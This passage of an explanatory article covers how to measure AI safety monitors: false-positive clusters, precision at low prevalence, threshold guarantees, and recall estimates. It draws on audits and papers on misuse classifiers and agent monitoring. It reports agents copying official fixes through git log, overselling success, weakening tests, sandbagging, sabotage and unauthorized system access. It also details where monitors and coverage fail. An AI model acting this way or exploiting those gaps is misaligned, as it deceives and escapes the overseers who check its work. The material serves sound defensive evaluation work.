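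Flag rates are imprecise in small clusters. If the monitor flags 4 of 20 transcripts in a cluster, the flag rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. Among thousands of clusters, some will have unusual flag rates by chance, so it is worth checking a suspicious cluster on new transcripts before changing the monitor.

Averages can also agree when individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 password transcripts contain misuse, and the monitor flags 10 of the harmless ones. The flag rate matches the misuse rate, so the cluster looks fine, but every flag is a false alarm and the monitor has missed every real case. Each transcript has both scores, so the developer can compare them transcript by transcript within the cluster. Because these transcripts share roughly the same subject, this comparison is a rough version, on real traffic, of the tests with harmless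 lookalikes.

### Anthropic's audit of its safety classifiers

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) reports the best-known audit of this kind. It describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading raw conversations. The company renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to repeat the audit often. On 19,476 synthetic conversations, the tool put 94% into the right subject category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

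For the audit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for concern. Across clusters, the average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the classifiers' flag rate, so it accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates (r² = 0.50). Some of this agreement is to be expected, since almost any monitor would rate phishing as more concerning than meal planning.

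Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's scores as correct for this purpose, after finding them highly reliable. But reliable scores can still be wrong, as they were when a language model scored texts from the European consultation. A divergent cluster therefore means that the classifier or the model is mistaken, and someone has to read the conversations to find out which. If both make the same mistake, the cluster doesn't diverge and the audit misses the mistake.

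| Cluster | Result | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés and job applications | Harmless, often flagged | Personal information, which is also common in banned attempts to target or track people |
| Programming questions related to security or networking | Harmless, flagged | Mistaken for hacking |
| Combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons | Harmless, often flagged | None |
| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | Harmless, flagged too often | None |
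| Translations of sexually explicit text | Prohibited, often missed | None |
| Uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence | Concerning, 60% flagged | None |
| Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes | Concerning, 31% flagged | None |

Personal information is a plausible explanation for the flagged résumés, but Tamkin and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. The audit can't confirm it, because résumés differ from other conversations in many other ways. To test it, a developer could replace the names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and rescore the résumés, then add the same details to an ordinary letter and score that. If personal information is the cause, flags should disappear from the résumés and appear on the letter.

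Anthropic's announcement of its tool *Clio* (2024) reports that classifiers occasionally mistook programming questions about security, networking or web scraping for hacking attempts, but it does not explain why. The cause could be the security vocabulary or the code itself, which may be the same in an attack and in a test of one's own network.

The false positives on game statistics have at least two possible causes. An illustrative example in the Clio paper lists sword attacks, fire damage and a character's armor, so the violent words are the obvious cause. But the example is also dense with abbreviations and numbers, and a classifier might wrongly flag any text in that format. Putting baseball statistics in the same layout would test the format, and describing the combat in ordinary sentences would test the vocabulary.

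The developer could run a similar comparison for the translations by pairing one explicit passage with a request to translate it and then with a request to continue it. A lower score for the translation request would suggest that the classifier treats translation as harmless. If both scores are low, the classifier may perform poorly in the passage's language.

The classifiers flagged 31% of conversations in the role-play cluster, but this flag rate is not their recall, because some of those conversations may have stayed within the rules. If only 40% broke the rules, a flag rate of 31% could be nearly right. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got the content, because Claude may have refused.

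### Coordinated accounts and single incidents

Some true-positive clusters look like false positives. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. A reviewer who read only the conversations would have called any flag on them a false positive. Developers should therefore check how many accounts a cluster comes from, and whether their prompts share a template, before labeling the cluster harmless.

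Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio would also miss a single example of extreme misuse, because it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. For their safety work, they dropped the minimum cluster size that protects users' privacy in other uses of Clio, but one conversation among a million still doesn't form a cluster.

Serious cases can be rare, as a 2026 search by Anthropic shows. In four incidents during security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged and found the four incidents again, but no others as severe.

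Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which is too rare for any cluster audit to find. The scan instead looked for something that any such incident would probably leave in the transcript. But Anthropic already knew of all four when it ran the scan, so finding them again is weak evidence of how many unknown incidents it would catch. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, so a better monitor would not have found it.

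### Comparing groups instead of scores

Clio's audit depends on a concern score, and a model may give a low score to misbehavior it doesn't recognize. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents fix known software problems. Some agents found the official fix by running `git log`, a command that lists earlier changes to a project. Claude Opus 4.6 judged this to be "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after receiving a report that described it.

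Hodoscope doesn't score actions as good or bad. It compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same tasks, and finds actions that are unusually common in one group. A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out names specific to the project. An encoder embeds the summaries, and a method called t-SNE arranges them on a flat map that keeps similar summaries close together. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. For group $g$ at point $p$, the density difference is

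$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the estimated density of group $g$ and $K$ is the number of groups. If three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02 at one point, the difference for the densest is 0.30 − (0.04 + 0.02)/2 = 0.27. A reviewer reads actions from the areas with high values. Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order, which favors such areas but keeps moving to new parts of the map so that the reviewer doesn't read many copies of the same action.

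Zhong and colleagues tested the reading order on three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total. In Commit0, agents rewrite code removed from a project. The tasks in ImpossibleBench can't be passed without cheating. The SWE-bench runs came from an evaluation that accidentally exposed the official fixes. The table shows the average position of the first action that was clearly misbehavior.

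| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With an older language model and encoder | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The comparison between groups, the method's main idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On SWE-bench, the summaries mattered most. Zhong and colleagues suggest that without them, actions may cluster by project or tool vocabulary instead of by what the agent was trying to do. This suggests that summarizing before encoding can reduce the influence of subject matter on a similarity monitor.

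These positions probably understate the work in a real search. Zhong and colleagues counted only within the group that contained the misbehavior, but a reviewer who doesn't know where to look would have to read from several groups. They also chose not to measure precision, because Hodoscope is meant to supply candidates for review. The results show how soon a reviewer finds real misbehavior, but not how many distinctive clusters are harmless.

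A person has to review a distinctive cluster to decide what it means, because it may only reflect one model's preferred way of debugging. In the SWE-bench runs, one model used `git log` for 79 of its 4,006 actions, and these formed a visible cluster. Programmers use that command every day, so the reviewer has to check whether the agent copied a fix it found in the log.

The lead on Commit0 was new. MiniMax-M2.5's runs contained a distinctive cluster of commands that searched the project's history, and reading them showed the agent copying the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and it took almost four times as long. Four other models' scores fell by about 12.5 points each. The drop is strong confirmation of the copying by MiniMax-M2.5, because the score doesn't depend on how anyone reads the transcripts. The evidence is weaker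 for the other models, because all the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that a 12.5-point drop would be only two of them.

Hodoscope can also miss cheating when every group cheats equally often, because no group stands out, and it can miss a single bad run, which may not form a cluster. A developer could still adapt the method to a monitor's flags by comparing reviewed false alarms with confirmed cases. Actions that are common only among the false alarms would show which harmless work the monitor wrongly flags as misuse.

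### False alarms in biology and security

A transcript's source sometimes explains why it was flagged better than its content does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of contractors' conversations with Claude that took place while safeguards were missing. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message written by a person and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for biology. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

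About 95% of the flags fell on two known groups, which could be found without embeddings. Whether these flags were false alarms depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A red-teamer who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen has produced harmful text, which a monitor for dangerous content should flag but a monitor for malicious users should not.

A developer who exempts a cluster such as red-teaming should keep reading a random sample from it. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its contractors could probably have hired an attacker, and a red-teaming job would have given that person cover. Reading 30 of the 378 transcripts doesn't rule this out. If 10% of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 4% chance of containing none of them. If 5% had been concerning, the chance would have been about 20%.

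In security, developers may deliberately accept false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wide safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, so its classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than the earlier Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

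The system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so a legitimate request that is blocked because it falls inside the deliberate margin doesn't count. A company can therefore lower its false-positive rate by widening what it intends to block. An evaluator should also ask what share of all benign requests the classifier blocks.

Tests on synthetic conversations can miss false-positive clusters. Anthropic reported that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of harmful synthetic exchanges with no false positives, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test exchanges were harmful, so relatively few were harmless. The company took the result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching, medicine or research. Synthetic text is weak evidence for that conclusion, since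 few people would have thought to include game statistics when testing a classifier for harmful conversations.

### Self-assessment and agreement between monitors

Developers can screen all their traffic at low cost without embeddings. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. The system reuses the results of Claude's earlier processing of the conversation, so the assessment needs little extra computation. The added cost is under 2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*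 (2026).

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another monitor rather than recall.

Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 700 are harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, so the reported figure is 78%, but its recall could range from 48% to 100%. Recall is 100% if self-assessment flags all 700 harmful conversations that the classifier flagged and the 300 it missed. Recall is 48% if the 780 include all 300 harmless conversations and only 480 harmful ones, and self-assessment also misses the 300 that the classifier missed.

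The same applies to the 94%, which excludes any serious case the stronger classifier missed. If the false-positive rate uses the same reference, some "false positives" may be real misuse that only self-assessment caught. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, it found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer, involving child abuse. This is good evidence that self-assessment catches misuse the other monitors miss, but it doesn't show how often.

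Claude's training makes its agreement with a reference classifier still harder to interpret. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to assess conversations from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and part of its later training rewarded it for giving priorities close to that model's. Claude can therefore inherit the stronger model's blind spots, and a reference classifier that shares them would not reveal them. Another result is more encouraging. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell, so Claude was not just matching conversations to familiar examples.

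Every night the system groups flags by organization and sends the organizations with many serious flags to the safety team for review. This can expose an attacker who spreads requests over many conversations. It can also put a false-positive cluster at the top of the list, because a company that tests its clients' security would produce many flags for legitimate work.

For such customers, Anthropic adds a note to the hidden instruction, stating, for example, that the customer has permission to look for weaknesses in a particular open-source system. Claude then accepts work on that system and continues to flag attacks on others. The note supplies a fact that the transcript doesn't contain, and it is narrower than exempting the customer or the subject entirely. A similarity monitor has no obvious way to use such a note, because adding a sentence about permission to a text may barely change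 its embedding.

### Revising a monitor after false alarms

When the monitor is an LLM judge, a developer can respond to false alarms by rewriting its instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, describes judges built to detect two behaviors in 8,600 real coding sessions. One was overselling success, such as declaring that all tests had been converted after deleting one that failed. The other was monitor evasion, defined as weakening testing or review without the user's permission.

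Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behavior from a plain description, annotated transcripts and examples of other rubrics. The team reviewed the drafts and rewrote them where necessary. Each rubric contains a definition, a procedure for deciding, and worked examples from runs that someone had checked. The judge marks close decisions as a "tough call", and reviewers can check these for gaps in the definition. It marks a case as severe only if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a live product.

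Further steps in the procedure targeted false positives among the severe cases, where even a low error rate could produce a large share of false alarms. In the public part of the data, the judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions, or about 95. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sessions, about 49 of those 95 would have been false alarms.

Transluce's own coding sessions offer a partial check on false alarms. The reported rate of severe monitor evasion there was 0.0% of 3,671 sessions, or at most one session, so the judge raised very few false alarms on that traffic. However, the public sessions come from other people and projects, and might contain a harmless practice that Transluce's engineers don't have, such as a standing agreement that the agent may merge its own code.

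Another common response is to add examples to a judge's instructions, but this can make the judge worse. Zhong and colleagues took six actions from the clusters that Hodoscope had found in ImpossibleBench, explained why each was cheating, and added them to the instructions of four monitors. At a false-positive rate of 5%, recall rose from 36% to 44% for GPT-4.1, an older model, but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular kinds of cheating.

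Examples of harmless text carry a similar risk to examples of misbehavior. Karne's hard negatives, for instance, apparently taught a guard model to treat indirect requests on sensitive subjects as safe. After correcting a false-positive cluster, a developer should score new harmless transcripts from the cluster and unsafe ones on the same subject. If the monitor no longer flags either group, it has learned to ignore the subject.

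## Precision and recall when unsafe behavior is rare

Correcting a cluster of false positives lowers a monitor's false-positive rate, but even a low rate can produce many more false alarms than real cases when nearly all transcripts are safe. Test sets rarely reveal this problem because evaluators include a much higher proportion of unsafe examples than real traffic contains.

### How rarity lowers precision

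A monitor's precision follows from its recall $r$, its false-positive rate $f$ and the prevalence $\pi$, which is the share of all transcripts that are unsafe. The monitor flags a share $r$ of the unsafe transcripts and a share $f$ of the safe ones, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 800 of the unsafe transcripts and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Its precision is 800 / 10,790, or 7.4%, so reviewers read more than 12 safe transcripts for each unsafe one.

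The same monitor would look excellent in a test where one transcript in ten is unsafe.

| Prevalence | Unsafe transcripts per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

The base rate in the second row is close to the rate of severe misbehavior that Transluce found in coding sessions. In the third row, perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.08% would raise it to 50%.

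*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports precision on 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 3.56% were harmful. Before fine-tuning, five classifiers had precisions from 5% to 50%, depending on the model and on whether it received the response. After fine-tuning, the best one reached 74.9% precision and 87.6% recall, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of 7.5%, almost exactly that of the invented monitor.

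Results for LLM judges need the same conversion. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests on the MALT transcripts with newer models. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In the developer's million transcripts, a 5% false-positive rate would produce 49,950 false alarms, so precision could not exceed 2%.

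Hall and Thompson conclude that such models are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate works by correcting the share of flagged transcripts, $q$, for the monitor's errors:

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Estimating the prevalence of misbehavior from the share of transcripts a monitor flags works much better when the misbehavior is common than when it is rare. If a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it flags 6.8% of transcripts, the estimated prevalence is 2%. Misjudging the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points changes that estimate only to 1.9% or 2.1%. But if the true prevalence is 0.1%, the monitor flags 5.09% of transcripts, and the same mistake gives an estimate of 0.2% or one below zero.

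### Review capacity and the cost of a miss

The developer could choose a stricter threshold that lowers recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The monitor would then raise 500 true alarms and 999 false ones, for a precision of 33%. At five minutes per transcript, reviewing every flag would take about 125 hours, compared with about 900 hours at the original threshold.

If reviewers have only 125 hours, the stricter threshold is better. They would find all 500 unsafe transcripts it flags, whereas a random 1,500 of the 10,790 transcripts flagged by the looser threshold would contain only about 111 unsafe ones.

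If the developer can pay for more review, the choice of threshold depends on how much harm a missed unsafe transcript does. The looser threshold catches 300 more unsafe transcripts but requires 9,291 more reviews, or 31 for each additional catch. Using it makes sense if catching one more unsafe transcript is worth more than two and a half hours of a reviewer's time. That is surely true when an agent leaks an administrator's password, but perhaps not when it exaggerates its success in a summary. If a flag blocks the session instead of sending it to review, the developer also has to consider the harm to users from 9,990 false alarms.

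A cascade can improve this trade-off. Suppose an LLM judge reads the 10,790 flagged transcripts and keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms. Reviewers then receive 760 real cases and about 200 false alarms, a precision of 79%. Precision is this high because 7.4% of the transcripts the judge reads are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of all transcripts. But the developer has to measure the judge's 2% false-alarm rate on transcripts that the first monitor flagged, because many of those are safe transcripts on similar topics to unsafe ones, and a judge will probably make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic.

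### What counts as one alarm

These calculations assume that the false-positive rate is a rate per transcript. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that evaluators usually measure error rates per row of a dataset, while reviewers spend their time on whole tasks. If a safe task gives the monitor $n$ independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one is

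$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 5% per row, this gives 22.6% for a task with five rows, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Testing on more rows doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. If the developer had measured the 1% per message and every transcript had 20 messages, the monitor could flag about 182,000 safe transcripts instead of 9,990.

In practice, the chances are not independent, because messages in one session resemble one another. The rate per task can therefore be anywhere between $p$ and $np$ (capped at 100%), so an evaluator has to measure it directly.

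Gao tested whether activation probes could predict when an agent would carry out malicious instructions. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides such instructions in the results of the agent's tool calls. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

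Ten attempts per case is a demanding test, and Gao warns that the result does not estimate performance for an agent that runs once. But AUROC was also a poor guide to recall on other data. A probe combined with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 for detecting high-stakes requests but caught 64% of them at a threshold set for the same 5% limit.

A monitor with a lower AUROC can be the better choice when false alarms must be limited. Gao took a probe that predicts refusals and retrained it to focus on the range with few false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate limit, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms decreased. The result was exploratory, and a version trained for a 5% limit lost recall.

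A single overall rate can also hide where false alarms occur. At the 5% threshold, a text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of the AgentDojo cases, but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack. These rates are based on only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the developer would need more Slack cases to confirm the pattern.

### Error rates that the threshold does not produce

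An evaluator who uses the right unit can still report rates that the monitor would never produce. Xiao found such rates for all 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail, the word-overlap classifier from the email experiment.

An evaluator can find the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 by computing the share of safe texts that score at least 0.5. DonkeyRail's code instead used a list of error rates at the thresholds in the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. When 0.5 was not on the list, the code interpolated linearly between the two nearest thresholds. The result can be far from the true rate, which stays constant between neighboring scores and then jumps.

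In the largest published discrepancy, the reported share of safe texts flagged was 50.0%, but the correct share was 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. The classifier makes a single yes-or-no split, so it gives only two different scores. Suppose these are 0.01 and 0.99, and 1.5% of safe texts receive the higher one. Any threshold between the two scores, including 0.5, flags 1.5% of safe texts. A threshold of 0.01 flags all of them, so linear interpolation between the rates at 0.01 and 0.99 gives about 51% at a threshold of 0.5.

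In a million transcripts with a prevalence of 0.1%, that is the difference between about 500,000 false alarms and about 15,300. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of the 21 configurations and recall in the other two. The error was small for the main classifier, whose false-positive rate was 1.9% instead of the reported 2.2%. AUROC was unaffected because it does not depend on a particular threshold. Publishing the four counts behind each pair of rates would let readers catch such errors.

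### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm limit

Even a correctly counted false-positive rate can be too low by chance, especially when the count is zero. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a panel that verifies suspected reward hacks raised no false alarms on 102 legitimate solutions. If the true false-positive rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent cases would be $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, which gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit known as the rule of three. For the panel, the limit is 2.9%. At that rate, a monitor would raise about 29,000 false alarms on the developer's 999,000 safe transcripts. The paper concludes only that the panel does not flag ordinary solutions indiscriminately, which is a reasonable use of 102 cases.

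The same arithmetic lets a developer set a threshold with a guaranteed limit. The developer scores $m$ safe transcripts that played no part in training and flags only future transcripts that score higher than all of them. The chance that this threshold has a true false-positive rate above a limit $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence, the developer therefore needs

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

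This requires 59 safe transcripts for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for the 0.1% of the stricter threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23 safe units, too few even for a limit of 10%. The monitor therefore raised no flags, which Gao reports as an abstention instead of a false-positive rate of zero.

With more safe examples, the developer can lower the threshold and usually gain recall. For AgentDojo, Gao had 100 safe cases and could set the threshold for a 5% false positive limit at the second-highest score. Only one case (1%) scored above it, and the gap between 1% and 5% allows for the chance that the sample understates the true false positive rate.

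*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, a related system by Mona Schirmer, Metod Jazbec and colleagues. The system measures the false-alarm rate at many thresholds, adds a small margin to each rate, and picks the threshold that flags the most outputs while staying within a chosen limit. That limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed detections. With a 20% limit, the system caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in one collection but only 32% in another. The same limit would also allow nearly 200,000 false alarms in the developer's million transcripts.

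The guarantee assumes that the safe examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will screen. Sessions from one customer's template are not independent, so 3,000 of them provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent sessions. On AgentDojo, thresholds set to limit false alarms to 10% produced them on 18.7% and 20.0% of test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the distributions almost certainly differed. In Xiao's email experiment, a threshold that had raised no false alarms in calibration failed on new templates and formats. A model update can also make a threshold fail, so the guarantee holds only while conditions remain as they were during calibration.

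If a developer uses unlabeled traffic as the safe examples, a few unsafe transcripts will probably be among them, even though nearly all of the traffic is safe. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 2,995 would contain about three. If one of them has the highest score in the sample, the threshold is set at the score of a real violation. The false-alarm limit still holds, but the monitor misses every unsafe transcript that scores lower. The developer should therefore read the highest-scoring examples before setting the threshold.

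### Estimating recall from unflagged transcripts

Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed cases are scattered among transcripts that nobody has reviewed. In the developer's million transcripts, the looser threshold leaves 989,210 unflagged. Of these, 200 are unsafe, but the developer doesn't know that count.

Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts, which takes 250 hours, and find nothing unsafe. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the unsafe share at 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, so the monitor could have missed about 989 unsafe transcripts. It caught 800, so its recall could be as low as 800 / 1,789, or 45%.

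Finding no misses is also unsurprising. With 200 misses among 989,210 transcripts, a sample of 3,000 contains 0.6 misses on average, and 55% of such samples contain none. To show that recall is at least 75%, reviewers would have to read about 11,100 transcripts without finding a miss. A sample of that size would contain about two misses on average, so reviewers would find none only about one time in ten.

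The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every unsafe transcript they read. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) suggests that this is optimistic for deliberate sabotage. Three to six people audited each transcript, and together they identified 17 of 33 sabotage mechanisms at least partially. Two audits per transcript by OpenAI's Astra also identified 17, as did two by Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If the developer's reviewers recognize only half of the unsafe transcripts they read, finding none in 3,000 is consistent with up to about 1,978 misses and recall as low as 29%.

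Wrongly calling a safe transcript unsafe matters just as much as the reverse mistake. Each transcript in the sample represents about 330 unflagged ones, so three such mistakes would add 989 nonexistent misses to the estimate. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, two people disagreed on 7.4% of the 1,050 responses they both labeled. A second person should therefore check every miss a reviewer reports.

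### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more misses in the same number of hours by reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold. This is stratified sampling. The developer divides the unflagged transcripts into bands by score, draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the band. If band $h$ holds $N_h$ transcripts, and reviewers read $n_h$ and find $x_h$ unsafe, the estimated number of misses is

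$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

| Score band (invented data) | Unflagged transcripts | Read | Unsafe found | Transcripts that each one represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,500 | 9 | 13 | 120 |
| Middle | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Low | 769,210 | 500 | 0 | 1,538 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 120 misses, which gives a recall of 800 / 920, or 87%. Leaving out the weights would greatly underestimate recall. Reviewers found 9 unsafe transcripts in 3,000, and applying that 0.3% rate to all unflagged transcripts would give 2,968 misses and a recall of 21%.

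The 87% estimate is still too high, because the true number of misses is 200. Sampling error in the top band alone makes any recall from 78% to 94% plausible, and the other two bands add much more uncertainty. Finding one unsafe transcript in the low-band sample would add 1,538 estimated misses and cut the recall estimate to 33%. Even if none of the 500 transcripts in that sample are unsafe, the rule of three allows for up to about 4,600 misses in the band. Stratified sampling therefore gives better evidence about misses that score just below the threshold, but is less likely to catch misses that score low.

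Low-scoring misses are a particular concern for similarity monitors. For example, a monitor can give a low score to a transcript in which an agent takes over a logged-in session without mentioning a password. To look for such cases, the developer can sort transcripts into bands using a different source, such as server records or an LLM judge's scores, and read more transcripts from the bands that look suspicious.

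A second monitor can also be used to estimate recall without a large random sample. Suppose it finds 600 confirmed unsafe transcripts, and the first monitor had flagged 480 of them. If the monitors' misses are unrelated, the first monitor's overall recall is estimated at 80%. But if both respond to explicit wording, the first might have flagged 570 of the 600, and the estimate of 95% would be too high. The 78% reported for Anthropic's self-assessment has the same weakness, because it is a share of what another classifier flagged.

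### What constructed transcripts can replace

At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts to find 300 unsafe ones. Constructing 300 is much easier. If the monitor flags 240 of the constructed transcripts, its recall on that set is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 84%.

In offline monitoring, monitors and then people check the work of a company's internal agents after the agents have acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organization, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic test these monitors. Both companies construct transcripts containing the kinds of harmful actions a misaligned model might take and check whether their monitors flag them.

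Testing a monitor on constructed transcripts avoids the search for rare real examples, but it still requires knowing which kinds of unsafe behavior occur in practice and how often. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of agents that write openly about stealing a password and 40% of those that quietly use someone else's token. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 67.5%. If nine in ten real cases are the quiet kind, the monitor's recall in use is 45.5%. Constructing more transcripts does not reveal that proportion, and the transcripts cannot cover types of misuse that the people writing them did not think of. GovAI recommends that synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, because the results mean little otherwise.

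Staff reports are a more natural source of unsafe examples, but a biased one. OpenAI says that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

### Losses between the agent and the reviewer

The whole system's recall also depends on more than the monitor's recall. An unsafe transcript leads to a response only if the company monitors that session, the first monitor flags it, any later filters keep the flag, and a reviewer recognizes the problem. The table uses invented rates to show how many of the 1,000 unsafe transcripts remain after each stage.

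| Stage | Share that continues | Unsafe transcripts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the session | 85% | 850 |
| The first monitor flags the transcript | 80% | 680 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 90% | 612 |
| A reviewer recognizes the problem | 75% | 459 |

A company that published only the monitor's result would report 80%, although the whole system catches 46%. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags reach a person after later filters discard some. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring. It recommends publishing the share of model outputs the company monitors, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends publishing the delay between an attack and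 its detection, because an agent can use a stolen password long before anyone reads the transcript.

The first of these losses can be large. METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from its internal agents that run on GPT-5.5 or models at least as capable, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Even a perfect monitor would miss any unsafe behavior in the rest. The share of unsafe behavior missed could be higher or lower than the share of traffic missed, depending on where agents misbehave. Anthropic missed the fourth of its security incidents at this stage because it had relied on an AI agent's search, and discovered the omission only while collecting transcripts for METR.

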